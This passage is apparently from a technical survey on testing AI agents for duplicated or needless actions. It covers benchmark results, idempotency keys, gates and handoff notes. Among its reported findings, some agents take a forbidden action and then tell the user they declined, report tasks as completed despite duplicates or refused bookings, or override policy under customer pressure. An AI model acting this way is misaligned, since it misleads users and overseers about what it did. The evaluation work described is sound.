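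The instructions also changed, so the checker's report may not have made the difference. An agent told to look for problems may think it should find some, while an agent given an empty list has nothing to do. Wynter acknowledges this and didn't test the checker with the broader instruction. The study also had only five correct pull requests, and its agents couldn't compile the code or run tests, so they had less evidence than FixedBench's agents usually had. Wynter is affiliated with the company that makes the checker.

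Outside feedback didn't always prevent needless edits. When Haiku and Sonnet received comments on the correct pull requests from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, each model edited the code in 12 of 15 runs.

An agent that relies on a checker can also leave work unfinished. One planted defect broke four calls to the same function, but CodeAssure reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed only that call and left the other three broken. Without the checker, it fixed all four calls every time.

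### Paired tasks in AgentAbstain

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated services. The two versions in each pair differ in one detail, and the agent should act in one but refuse or ask a question in the other. In one pair, the agent has to write a briefing from the approved 2024 draft of a policy. It should stop in the version where the file is marked 2024 but the official registry lists 2025. The benchmark covers eight reasons for holding back, but does not include work that already exists, so it tests restraint in general rather than the handling of duplicates.

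As in NFTBench, an agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score 0%. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 59.5% and 59.4%. On average, models were right in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for restraint. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better on restraint than on action.

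As in the FixedBench runs, noticing the problem often wasn't enough to stop the agent. On tasks where the reason to stop appeared only in a tool's output, 74% of failures came after the agent had received that output and carried on. In 2.6% of runs that called for restraint, the agent took the forbidden action and then told the user that it had declined.

Liu and colleagues also tried adding instructions about restraint to AgentAbstain's prompts. The stricter version told the agent to check that the request was clear, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask if it wasn't. The results depended on how each model behaved beforehand:

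| Model | Acted when it should: before, after | Held back when it should: before, after | Both versions right: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7%, 84.7% | 44.0%, 75.1% | 40.1%, 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.9%, 87.6% | 43.0%, 67.0% | 36.9%, 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.1%, 56.4% | 79.0%, 92.9% | 59.1%, 51.2% |

Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro had acted too often, and the instruction helped both. Their sensitivity also improved, perhaps because the researchers wrote the instruction with the benchmark's eight reasons in mind. Opus 4.7 was already about equally likely to act wrongly or miss a needed action, and its sensitivity hardly changed. It gained 13.9 percentage points on tasks that called for restraint but lost 19.7 on those that called for action. If both kinds of task were equally common, the instruction would be worthwhile for Opus 4.7 only if a wrong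 action did at least 1.4 times as much harm as a missed one. Under the hypothetical figures in the earlier table, that would be true for payments but not for reminders.

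## Finding out why an agent repeated the work

Duplicates with different causes need different remedies. An agent that never looked at the board may only need a reminder to look, but a reminder won't help an agent that found the release task and created another one anyway. Lai and colleagues attribute the failures on ClawForge's resume tasks to agents that don't look first. To confirm this, a tester has to read the run itself, because the final state shows two tasks on the board whatever the cause.

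### From the duplicate back to its cause

In the version 2.4 example, suppose that a run ends with two release tasks on the board. The tester can work through four steps:

1. Use the effect ledger to identify the original task and the duplicate, and note whether the original predates the run or the agent created it.
2. Find the first write that repeated existing work, here the `create_task` call that made the duplicate.
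3. List everything the agent had read by then, and search those results for the original task.
4. If the original appears there, read what the agent wrote about it before creating the duplicate.

The answers point to one of five causes. For each one, the tester can change a single thing and run the task again.

| Cause | Sign in the transcript | Change that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never looked | It didn't read the board before creating the task | Show the board's tasks in the first observation |
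| Its search missed the task | It searched the board, but the results don't include the task | Make the same search return the task |
| It took the task for something else | The results include the task, but the agent treats it as other work or ignores it | Add a line to the task saying that it tracks release 2.4 |
| It recognized the task and rebuilt it anyway | It writes that the task exists, then creates another | Say in the instruction that leaving finished work alone counts as success |
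| It lost track of its own earlier write | It created the original itself, earlier in the run | Show its earlier call and the result again just before the second write |

If the diagnosis is right, the change should make duplicates rarer. Runs vary, so the tester needs several with the change and several without it. The tester should also make the same change in a version of the test where the task doesn't exist yet, to check that the agent still creates it.

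An agent may recognize a task without writing anything about it, so you often can't tell from the transcript alone whether it mistook the task or knowingly rebuilt it. If the duplicates stop after you add the line about release 2.4, the agent probably hadn't understood what the task was; if they continue, it probably had. In some FixedBench runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 likewise edited code it had already recognized as fixed.

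### Replaying the moment before the duplicate

One way to find out why an agent repeated an action is to keep the run up to just before the duplicate, change one thing, and let the agent continue from there. This is more precise than rerunning the whole task, which lets other things vary too. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* uses this method at several hundred such points.

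In its test, a user gives the agent a purchasing plan and then asks for the steps one at a time, each with a new work order number. The agent books a step by writing a line that contains the step's code and the work order number. Sometimes the user mentions a finished step without asking for it to be redone, and the agent should only confirm that it is done. The researchers replayed 248 of these turns with Qwen3-235B and 227 with the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, sampling eight replies for each change. They also replayed 100 turns per model in a version where the agent books steps by calling tools. The table shows how often the agent booked the finished step again.

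| Change | Qwen3-235B, text | Qwen3-235B, tools | Qwen3.6-35B, text | Qwen3.6-35B, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 9% | 47% | 2% |
| Accurate checklist added to the user's message | 10% | 2% | 48% | 1% |
| Same checklist in the system prompt | 21% | 9% | 48% | 2% |
| "Already done, do not redo" added to the user's message | 1% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| Agent's own earlier booking rewritten as prose | 36% | 8% | 49% | 2% |
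| Agent's own earlier booking erased | 79% | 13% | 91% | 3% |

Qwen3-235B mostly failed to check whether a step was already done. In one unchanged replay of each turn, it repeated 52 steps, and in 42 of those cases it never mentioned that the step was done. It confirmed that the step's prerequisites were complete and then booked it. The conversation already contained evidence that the step was done, so "never looked" can also describe an agent that doesn't consult its own transcript.

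When Qwen3.6-35B repeated a booking, it was apparently citing the line that books a work order rather than trying to repeat the work. In 58 of its 103 repeats, it first wrote that the step was done and that it would not book a new work order, and then wrote the booking line. From the transcripts, the model seemed to recognize finished work and repeat it anyway, but the repeats almost disappeared when booking required a tool call.

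The checklist halved Qwen3-235B's repeats when it appeared in the user's message, but had no effect in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the conversation. A tester who put the list of board tasks only in the system prompt might therefore wrongly rule out a failure to look as the cause.

### Losing track of its own writes

On longer tasks, an agent has to keep track of more of its own work. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, asked agents to search code projects and submit a given number of different items, from 10 to 100. In one setup, GPT-5.4 had a duplicate submission rate of 66.3% and completed 16.7% of the tasks. Preventing agents from stopping early did not make them reliable on the larger tasks, because it didn't help them remember what they had submitted.

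The researchers then added a controller, ordinary software that stores the submitted identifiers and the search pages already seen. It removes repeated submissions, moves the agent on to new pages and blocks early stopping. With the controller, the same setup completed 77.8% of the tasks and made no duplicate submissions. The controller is a useful remedy, but this result doesn't confirm that the agent had lost track, because filtering out repeats would bring the duplicate rate to zero whatever their cause. To test that, Cai and colleagues would need to show the agent the list of submitted items without filtering its submissions.

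The form of a reminder can matter as much as its content. In the purchasing test, Qwen3-235B repeated 70 finished steps in 128 runs with ten-step plans. It repeated 34 steps when software added the five most relevant earlier exchanges, word for word, to each message, and 67 when a memory system called Mem0 added short prose notes instead. The repeats with Mem0 occurred in 66 turns, and in 28 of those turns the notes had named the finished step and its receipt number. When the agent repeated a step despite having the word-for-word excerpts, the excerpts never contained that step's receipt.

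Keeping its own list of finished steps also helped the agent, but on the ten-step plans, 24 of its 26 remaining repeats during a turn were of steps it had already marked as done. In those cases, the agent probably redid work it recognized as finished, rather than forgetting that it had done it.

### A record of task state and a gate

The main experiment in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* compares four ways of giving an agent the same information. Two of them use a record that software keeps outside the conversation. At the start, a call to the model turns the user's plan into a list of steps and prerequisites. Each step then has one of four statuses:

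- **Cancelled:** the user has cancelled it.
- **Done:** a receipt shows that the agent carried it out. A written claim that it is done does not count.
- **Blocked:** at least one prerequisite is unfinished.
- **To do:** none of the above applies.

When a request arrives, another call to the model, the matcher, identifies which step the user means and whether the user has explicitly ordered a redo. In one setup, the software then adds an instruction to the message, such as "already done, do not redo". In another, the software acts as a gate: it adds the same instruction and also refuses to book a step that is cancelled or blocked, or one that is already done unless the user has ordered a redo. The other two setups give the agent only the conversation, or the conversation and an accurate checklist.

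The researchers counted a run as successful only if the agent carried out every step it should have and none that it shouldn't. These are the results for ten-step plans, with 128 runs per cell:

| What the agent gets | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Instruction for each request | 84% | 88% | 68% |
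| Instruction and gate | 98% | 95% | 98% |

The high scores behind the gate mostly reflect the accuracy of the record. A simple program that books every request without remembering anything scores 99% behind the same gate. The success rate also doesn't show how often the gate refused a booking, which is the behavior a tester wants to study, so the number of refusals should be reported with it. In Qwen3-235B's 128 runs without reasoning, the gate refused 23 bookings.

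A gate can block a wrong action but can't make the agent take the right one, so a mistake in the record can turn a possible duplicate into an omission. When the researchers deliberately corrupted records so that the only error was a step falsely marked as done, all 12 runs failed, usually because the agent believed the instruction and skipped the step.

The matcher can cause the same problem. When another model reworded the requests, the matcher's accuracy fell from 100% to about 98%, and success with the gate fell from 100% to 78%. Success with only the conversation or the checklist did not change significantly.

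When a booking is refused, the agent's reply can also mislead the user. In one set of runs with Qwen3.6-35B, the agent learned of a refusal only on the next turn, and 70 of the 86 refused bookings came with a reply that implied the work was complete. Telling the agent within the same turn eliminated such replies.

### Airline bookings, where the gate helped one model

The researchers also added a gate to the airline tasks in τ²-bench, the customer service benchmark. A model turned the airline's policy into 16 rules, and the gate checked each write against the rules and the current database. Two milder versions showed the agent the relevant facts and rules, or refused a forbidden write once and allowed it if the agent repeated the call. Qwen3-235B attempted 50 tasks twice with each version:

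| Version | Tasks passed | Runs with a wrong write | Rule-breaking writes carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added checks | 39% | 54% | 26 |
| Facts and rules shown | 52% | 38% | 4 |
| One refusal, then allowed | 49% | 44% | 8 |
| Gate | 54% | 35% | 0 |

The gate raised the pass rate by 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 4 to 26. The three added checks had pass rates too close to rank. When the agent could override a refusal, it sometimes gave in to the simulated customer, for example by cancelling an ineligible booking because the customer said a colleague had promised it.

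The gate made no clear difference for Qwen3.6-35B. The model's pass rate rose from 73.0% to 75.5%, a change well within what chance could produce, and the share of tasks it passed on all four attempts fell from 56% to 52%. Without the gate, it broke a rule in only 3.5% of runs, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. Most of its mistakes were wrong details in permitted requests, such as the wrong flight, which the rules couldn't catch.

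These results provide little evidence about duplicates because the refused writes were mainly ineligible cancellations, wrong compensation amounts and forbidden changes to bookings. A similar gate could stop a second refund if the database recorded the first one, but this study didn't test that.

### PM-Bench, where the gate could hurt

A gate works less well when the agent has to judge whether it is time to act. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later. An agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps with 81 scored tasks, such as taking medication at 9 p.m. or booking an appointment when a slot opens. It has to check a hidden clock and other hidden information sources, then choose the tasks that are due from a menu that also contains decoys.

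The score, called Set-F1, penalizes both missed tasks and wrong selections:

Set-F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of due tasks selected, *FP* the number of selections that were not due, and *FN* the number of due tasks not selected at the right step. If an agent selects 40 due tasks, makes 10 wrong selections and misses 41 due tasks, it scores 80/131, or about 61%. In Liu and Gabriel's tests of eight models, the best setup averaged 65.1%. It let the agent turn on periodic reminders to check the hidden sources.

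*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* added its record and gate to the same simulated week, running each setup four times:

| What the agent gets | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 67% | 63% |
| A list it keeps itself | 71% | 66% |
| The software's record | 77% | 72% |
| Instructions about what is due | 71% | 72% |
| Gate based on whether a task seems due | 70% | 55% |
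| Gate based only on recorded status | 72% | 66% |

Showing the record was the best approach with Qwen3-235B and tied for best with Qwen3.6-35B. The gate that checked whether a task was due did worst with Qwen3.6-35B because its matcher identified only 37% of due tasks. It blocked about 21.5 selections per run, including 16.8 correct ones.

The record reduced Qwen3-235B's false alarms from 7.8 to 1.0 per run, but the agent still missed all 15 tasks whose cue appeared only in a hidden source other than the clock. A record can help an agent that has lost track, but it isn't enough for one that doesn't look for new information. PM-Bench doesn't measure duplicates directly, because finished tasks disappear from the menu. The four runs also repeated a single week, so other weeks might give different results.

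### Taking over another agent's work

When one agent takes over from another, it can inspect the work, read notes about it, or both. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much inspection the notes save. They had a Qwen model start 75 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified and interrupted it at set points, such as after its first edit or first test result, which produced 181 partly finished tasks. Three models then continued these tasks from the same code with one of four handoffs: the code alone, the first agent's full log, a prose summary, or structured notes with fixed fields for edits, test results and remaining doubts.

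The researchers measured effort in events, meaning the model's actions and the tools' outputs. With only the code, the Qwen successor needed a median of 99 events. This fell to 41 with the full log, 53 with the summary and 55 with the structured notes. For Devstral, another coding model, the figures were 175, 73, 123 and 125, in the same order. Much of the extra work went into finding out what the first agent had changed and tested. The first prompt had a median of about 10,000 characters with either the summary or the structured notes, and 87,000 with the full log. The event counts leave out the work of writing the summary or notes.

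Notes had different effects on finished and unfinished work. In 61 cases, the first agent had already fixed the bug, and the successor only had to avoid breaking the fix. In another 110, the bug still needed work. The table gives the number of tasks solved at the end, calculated from the published percentages:

| Successor and starting state | Code only | Full log | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
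| Qwen, already fixed (of 61) | 54 | 57 | 56 | 58 |
| Gemma, already fixed (of 61) | 58 | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| Devstral, already fixed (of 61) | 47 | 58 | 60 | 57 |
| Qwen, unfinished (of 110) | 26 | 30 | 31 | 29 |
| Gemma, unfinished (of 110) | 19 | 26 | 17 | 18 |
| Devstral, unfinished (of 110) | 15 | 27 | 18 | 23 |

Devstral broke 14 of the 61 working fixes when it had only the code, but one when it had a summary. Gemma did slightly worse on unfinished work with either kind of notes than with the code alone, although a difference of one or two tasks could easily be chance. KC and Budathoki found that notes sometimes left out an important test command or warning, and that successors sometimes relied on the first agent's mistaken interpretation. In one task, the structured notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed. The successor failed with those notes but succeeded with the summary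 or the log.

These scores don't measure how often successors made needless changes, because an agent that rewrites a working fix still passes if the tests pass. Agents were also warned in every prompt that the task might already be solved and asked to preserve changes that met the request. The results therefore don't contradict the high rates of needless edits that FixedBench found when agents received only a bug report.

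### When the notes say that the work is done

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) presents HSC-Bench, which checks both what a successor agent reports and what it does. Of its 739 continuation tasks, 386 use tools, and many of these involve an order whose delivery address the first agent has already updated. Six models took over with either the end of the earlier conversation or structured notes of the same length. The notes raised the share of runs that correctly reported completed actions from 77.3% to 87.3%, but the share with no more than one address update barely changed, from 95.5% to 95.3%.

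The second measure had almost no room to improve because it counts updates by both agents. In 15 tasks the first agent had already made several updates, so even a perfect successor could reach only about 96%. Across all the tool tasks, successors rarely repeated a completed update, and structured notes did not reduce the repeats. Repeats occurred in 18 of 2,316 runs where the successor received structured notes and 12 of 2,316 where it received the end of the conversation.

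The researchers looked more closely at 19 tasks in which both handoffs clearly recorded the completed update. Successors repeated the update in two of 114 runs with structured notes and in none with the end of the conversation. In one of those two runs, the agent also ended without sending the missing report. The repeats show that an agent can receive a clear record of finished work and still repeat it. They don't show that structured notes cause duplicates, because both were on the same task.

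The format of the notes made a larger difference to the rest of the work. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 52.1% of the continuation tasks with structured notes and in 42.8% with a prose summary. Some summaries had been cut to match the length of the notes. When Li and colleagues compared only uncut summaries with equivalent information, the structured notes still had a higher average score, but by a smaller margin. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 57.9% of the tasks with the full history and in 85.3% with a direct statement of the correct final state, so a large part of the difficulty was working out what the history implied.

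Notes can save an agent from rereading a long log or repeating old tests, but they can't guarantee that a task still exists. In the release example, the agent can check with one call to `list_tasks`, so it has little reason to rely on notes alone. Li and colleagues warn that one agent could pass a false record of completion to the next, leaving the work undone, but they didn't test this.

A tester could find out whether an agent trusts its notes or checks them by keeping the board and calendar the same and changing only the notes. One version would accurately list the release task as existing and the launch meeting as missing. A second would omit the task, and a third would falsely list the meeting as booked. An agent that trusts the notes would create a duplicate task with the second version and fail to book the meeting with the third, while an agent that checks the board and calendar would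 get all three right.

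## Testing agents when a write may or may not have happened

Checking the board for the release task is reliable when no request to create it is still in progress. After a timeout, the task may not be on the board yet even though an earlier request will still create it. An agent that lists the tasks at that moment correctly finds no release task and creates one, which leaves a duplicate once the earlier request completes. Testing this case requires an environment that can delay writes and lose replies, with an effect ledger that records which writes took effect.

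### The same error in different worlds

When `create_task` times out, the agent sees the same error whether the request was lost, took effect or is still in progress, but it needs to resend the request only if it was lost. A tester can reproduce this with matched worlds, which are copies of the environment that have the same task, starting state and error message and differ only in what happened to the write. Without an idempotency key, neither always retrying nor never retrying works in all of them. Sun introduced this design in *Did It Happen?* (2026), with 81 templates for software engineering tasks. According to Li, the five models in Sun's study retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable idempotency key.

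The response must not reveal whether the write took effect. In LIMBO, the matched responses are byte-for-byte identical, and the simulated clock advances by the same amount in both cases. Li also checked the agents' behavior for signs of a leak. The agents' first action after the timeout was the same in 87% of pairs of runs that differed only in whether the write had taken effect. Pairs of runs with the same write outcome agreed no more often, at 82%, so the agents apparently couldn't tell whether the write had happened.

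### LIMBO's services and faults

LIMBO, from September 2026, simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Its tasks come from 12 templates, such as billing several customers or announcing a release. The agent can also wait, ask a simulated on-call operator for help, or finish with a report that lists the operations it is unsure about. Among writes that create something, only customer charges and posts on one social platform accept an idempotency key.

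Each test run has at most one fault, attached to one particular write. Eight of the 12 fault modes leave the agent uncertain or mislead it:

| What the agent sees | What happened to the write | How to end with exactly one effect |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | It never took effect | Check, then send it again |
| Timeout | It took effect, but the reply got lost | Check, then leave it alone |
| Timeout | It takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | Reuse the same key, or wait and ask the operator |
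| Timeout | It takes effect between 40 seconds and 2 hours later | Reuse the same key |
| Server error | It never took effect | Check, then send it again |
| Server error | It took effect anyway | Check, then leave it alone |
| Timeout on a batch of rows | The first half took effect | Check, then send only the missing rows |
| Success | It took effect twice | Attach a key to the first request |

In a late commit, the write takes effect after the agent has stopped waiting. The last row is a redelivery, in which the network delivers one request twice. The other four modes are a temporary outage, a lasting outage, a rate limit and a renamed field. They produce clear errors, and the write never takes effect.

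Li tested nine models in a minimal harness and some of them in three production harnesses, for a total of 25,930 graded runs. A run counts as exactly-once successful if every required effect is in place at the end, the agent damaged nothing else, and the ledger contains no extra effects. Requests still in progress when the agent finishes take effect before grading, so a late duplicate counts even if the agent ends the run early.

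### Why checking first can't guarantee a single effect

The natural strategy is a read-back, a query made after the write to see whether it took effect, followed by a second request if it didn't. Late commits defeat this strategy, as a timeline of the release example shows:

| Time after the first request | World A: the request got lost | World B: the request is delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | The agent gets a timeout | The agent gets a timeout |
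| 15 seconds | `list_tasks` returns no release task | `list_tasks` returns no release task |
| 20 seconds | The agent sends a second request, which creates the task | The agent sends a second request, which creates the task |
| 90 seconds | Nothing happens, and the board has one task | The first request creates another task, and the board has two |

Li proves that every strategy based only on observation has this weakness, so more care doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a write has no key, and a strategy always completes the task within some time *T* after the timeout if the first request was lost. Let *λ* be the read lag, the time a new effect takes to show up in reads. Suppose also that the delayed request in world B takes effect more than *T* + *λ* after the timeout.

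1. In world A, only a second request can create the task, so the agent must send one by time *T*.
2. Up to that moment, every read in world B returns the same result as in world A, because the first request hasn't taken effect yet.
3. The agent can act only on what it sees, so it sends a second request in world B too.
4. The first request then takes effect as well, and world B has two tasks.

Randomizing the agent's choices doesn't help either. If the agent completes the task in world A with probability *p* by time *T*, it sends the second request in world B with the same probability, which creates a duplicate. An agent that never sends a second request avoids the duplicate but leaves the task undone in world A. This reasoning resembles Zhao and colleagues' bound on worlds that an agent's reads can't distinguish.

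If no request can take effect more than *Δ* seconds after the timeout, the agent can wait *Δ* + *λ* seconds and then check, and an empty result is final. Few services publish such a limit. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a query that is accurate and one that is final. A query can report the current state correctly while an older request is still in progress, so a test environment needs to specify whether each read tool's results are accurate and whether they are final.

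### Why reusing an idempotency key can

Suppose instead that the agent attaches the key `release-2.4-task` to its first request and reuses it when it retries. In world B, the second request creates the task at 20 seconds. When the first request arrives at 90 seconds, the board recognizes the key and doesn't create a second task.

The agent keeps sending the request with the same key until it gets a confirmation, so the write takes effect at least once. It also takes effect at most once, because the service carries out only one request per key. The same argument covers redelivery, as long as the first request had the key. For a batch, the service must also resume an interrupted request where it stopped.

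Idempotency keys may not prevent duplicates if the service handles them carelessly. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026) describes a simulated service that checks whether a key has been used when a request arrives but doesn't reserve the key while the request is in progress. If the first request is delayed after passing this check, a retry with the same key also passes and takes effect. The first request then takes effect too, because the service doesn't check again. Testers should therefore send two overlapping requests with the same key and count the effects, rather than rely on documentation that mentions idempotency keys.

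Keys also expire, and Zhu and colleagues note that an expired key doesn't justify a retry. *Building on Quicksand*, a 2009 paper on fault-tolerant systems, calls the key a "uniquifier" and recommends deriving it only from the request. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) does this by computing the key from the task, the tool and the arguments, so the same call always gets the same key. This makes retries safe, but it would also merge two identical reminders when the user wanted both.

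### Two agents checking at the same moment

Duplicates can also appear without any timeout if two agents work on the same release:

1. Agent 1 lists the tasks and finds none for the release.
2. Agent 2 lists the tasks and finds none for the release.
3. Agent 1 creates the task.
4. Agent 2 creates the task.

Both agents checked before acting, and both reads were accurate. Dominte's September 2026 blog post, *Your Idempotency Check Has a Race in It*, describes the same gap in ordinary software that looks up a key and then does the work. Such collisions are more common than chance would suggest, because the causes of duplicates tend to make them overlap. For example, a message queue may treat a slow worker as failed and send its message to a second worker while the first is still busy.

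The remedy is to make the check and the write a single step. A database can require each key to be unique, and each worker tries to insert the job's key before starting. If the insert adds a row, the worker continues; if not, another worker already has the job. Putting a separate lookup and insert in one database transaction may not help, because at a common isolation level two transactions can both find no existing key.

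This remedy works only if both agents use the same key, so a key that each agent makes up for its own run gives no protection. If an agent inserts the key and then crashes, the work may stay undone because the other agents skip it, unless the key and the work are saved together or the claim expires. A tester can check for collisions by starting two agents on the same board and holding back their first writes until both have read the board. LIMBO has only one agent per run, so its results don't cover collisions between agents.

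### How often agents duplicated writes

Li groups the models into six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and two weaker ones, GPT-5.4 mini and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. (The ninth, GPT-4.1, completed only 87% of its runs, so the group figures leave it out.) The table shows how often a run contained a duplicate effect:

| What happened to the write | Frontier models | Weaker models |
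|---|---|---|
| Took effect, but the agent got a timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Took effect, but the agent got a server error | 8% | 47% |
| Took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% | about 70% |
| Took effect twice through redelivery | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models handled lost replies well because they usually checked for the write before retrying. They were still willing to retry, since agents across all the models completed the task in 99% of runs where the write had never taken effect. Server errors misled agents more often than timeouts did, perhaps because a server error looks more like a definite failure.

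The same habit caused duplicates on late commits. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 got a timeout when posting an announcement on LinkedIn. It listed the recent posts, found no announcement and posted again. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the first attempt, and the agent reported the task as completed. In a run with the same fault, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator for help and ended up with one post. Its duplicate rate on late commits was 25%, the lowest of any model.

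Waiting a little before resending the write didn't prevent duplicates. In 123 runs with a late commit, the agent waited at least a minute, and all of them produced a duplicate. In nearly all of these runs, the read tools lagged, and the agent waited for the length of the lag, counting from the error. If a search lags by two minutes, a search two minutes after the timeout shows the state at the time of the timeout, before the delayed email went out.

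The 74% redelivery figure mostly reflects how many of the affected writes in LIMBO had no protection against repeats, so it is of little use for judging the models. The agent sees only a success message, so it can't react to the fault and can prevent the duplicate only by attaching a key in advance. All the models except GPT-4.1 scored within a point or two of each other. The same agents would produce a lower figure on a benchmark with more keys.

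### Stale reads and false reassurance

Lagging reads caused agents to duplicate writes that had already taken effect. When the reply was lost and the agent checked before retrying, 13.4% of runs ended with a duplicate if the read tool lagged behind writes, compared with 0.8% if it was up to date.

Across all faults where the write took effect after an error, frontier models duplicated 13% of the writes they had no way to check, compared with 28% of those with an up-to-date read tool and 31% of those with a lagging one. The last two groups exclude writes that accept keys or are naturally idempotent. Agents with no read tool asked the operator in 87% of runs, while those with one trusted its result, even if a request was still in progress. The comparison favors asking, because LIMBO's operator sees what happened to every failed write and answers truthfully within 15 simulated minutes. A colleague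 who only looks at the same board as the agent would know no more than the agent.

The agents were no more careful with writes they couldn't undo. After an uncertain result, they repeated the write without checking in 9.6% of runs when it was an email or comment, and in 6.3% when it was reversible. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but an agent that considered the harm of a duplicate should have been clearly more cautious with emails and comments.

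The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain. These figures partly reflect redeliveries, where the agent had no reason for doubt. Redeliveries account for nearly half of the 1,279 runs, by a rough calculation from Li's published rates. The reports after a timeout are more troubling, because the agent had seen an error and could have mentioned it.

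### Keys, waiting and automatic retries

To measure the effect of keys, Li changed the services so that every write that isn't naturally idempotent accepted a key. The only other change was to the tool descriptions, which explained the new option. Four models attached keys in 98% of runs with a fault, and their duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. On late commits it fell from 61% to 9%, and on redeliveries from 74% to 7%.

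The remaining duplicates on late commits came from missing or changed keys. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the first request had no key, and 68% of these retries produced a duplicate. Agents changed the key in two retries, for example by adding "-retry1", and both produced duplicates. Software that stores one key for each intended write and uses it on every retry, whatever key the agent supplies, would prevent duplicates from changed keys.

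A further experiment compared keys with waiting. When the agent tried to repeat an uncertain write, software held the repeat back until a set time had passed since the first request, plus any read lag, and then checked. The table shows the share of runs with a late commit that were exactly-once successful:

| Policy | Delay of 90 seconds | Delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average simulated time with the longer delays |
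|---|---|---|---|
| No added policy | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write, attached automatically | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Waiting worked better than keys when the delay was short and the wait was longer than the delay. With unpredictable delays, even an hour's wait did worse than keys and took far longer. The exact percentages depend on the range of delays Li chose, but any fixed wait fails if a request can take longer than that wait.

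Many client libraries, the ready-made code that programs use to contact a service, automatically resend failed requests without telling the program. When Li added up to three such retries after timeouts and server errors, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. The library had created the duplicate before the model saw a result. Retrying only after a rate limit or a temporary outage did no harm, because those errors mean the write didn't happen. A tester should check what the client library does before blaming a model for duplicates.

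The harness itself made little difference. With the original services, the duplicate rate was between 26% and 30% in all four harnesses.

### A guard that made one model less careful

Li also tested a guard, a software layer between the agent and the services. The guard attaches keys where a service accepts them. Before allowing a repeated write, it checks whether the earlier write took effect, and it blocks the repeat if no check is possible. It also reports to the model when an outcome is unknown.

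With the original services, the guard raised exactly-once success from 59% to 76% for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, the weakest of the four models it was tested on. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 77%. GPT-6 Sol got worse on late commits, where its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. Without the guard, it had asked the operator in 12% of these runs and relied on a check and a retry in 59%. The guard's message included a promise to check before any identical retry, and the model then asked in only 3% of runs and relied on a check and a retry in 88%. But the guard couldn't detect requests in progress either.

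*Verified Tool Calls* reports larger gains from a similar layer. In this August 2026 study, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana gave one Gemini model two business tasks and injected faults at three rates. At the highest rate, checking before each retry reduced runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. But the prompt for the comparison agent told it to retry without checking and to leave out keys, so the gain over an ordinary agent is probably smaller. The researchers acknowledge that the checker can be wrong when it reads stale data, and that overlapping requests can still cause duplicates if the service doesn't support keys.

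### What "exactly once" means to an agent

LIMBO's instructions end by asking that every action happen exactly once, which may make agents more careful than usual. Li removed that sentence and repeated the runs for six models. On faults that an agent can resolve by reading back the state, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22%. Most of the increase came from the weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%, while the frontier models' rate rose from 4% to 7%. On late commits the rate rose from 58% to 71%, and on redeliveries it hardly changed.

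A similar phrase had the opposite drawback in Retinraj's experiments with GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The tasks asked for exactly one invoice, ticket or payment, and the first attempt returned an error that left it unclear whether the write had happened. In 576 runs it had not, so the agent needed to send it again, but it successfully did so in only 39. The models seem to have read "exactly one" as a limit on tool calls.

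Longer instructions that defined the phrase and described how to recover raised the result to 576 of 576. In a later experiment, a single sentence explaining that "exactly one" referred to the final effect rather than the number of attempts produced 276 successful recoveries out of 288. Half of the error messages in these experiments contained misleading advice, which slightly lowered Luna's results but not Sol's. Benchmark instructions should therefore state the required outcome, such as "the customer should receive one invoice in total", and leave the number of tool calls open.

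### Judging the decision as well as the outcome

A retry can be a bad decision and still turn out well. If the agent sends a second request without a key, and the first one happened to fail, the ledger contains exactly one effect. RetryBench, whose model responses date from October 2026, separates the two questions. For Liu and colleagues, a retry is justified in only two situations:

- The service guarantees that a repeat with the same key won't create another effect, and the agent uses that key.
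- In every world that fits what the agent has seen, the first request has ended without an effect and can't take effect later.

The benchmark asks a model for a single decision after a timeout and an unreliable "not found" result. It then works out what that decision would lead to in each of three possible worlds:

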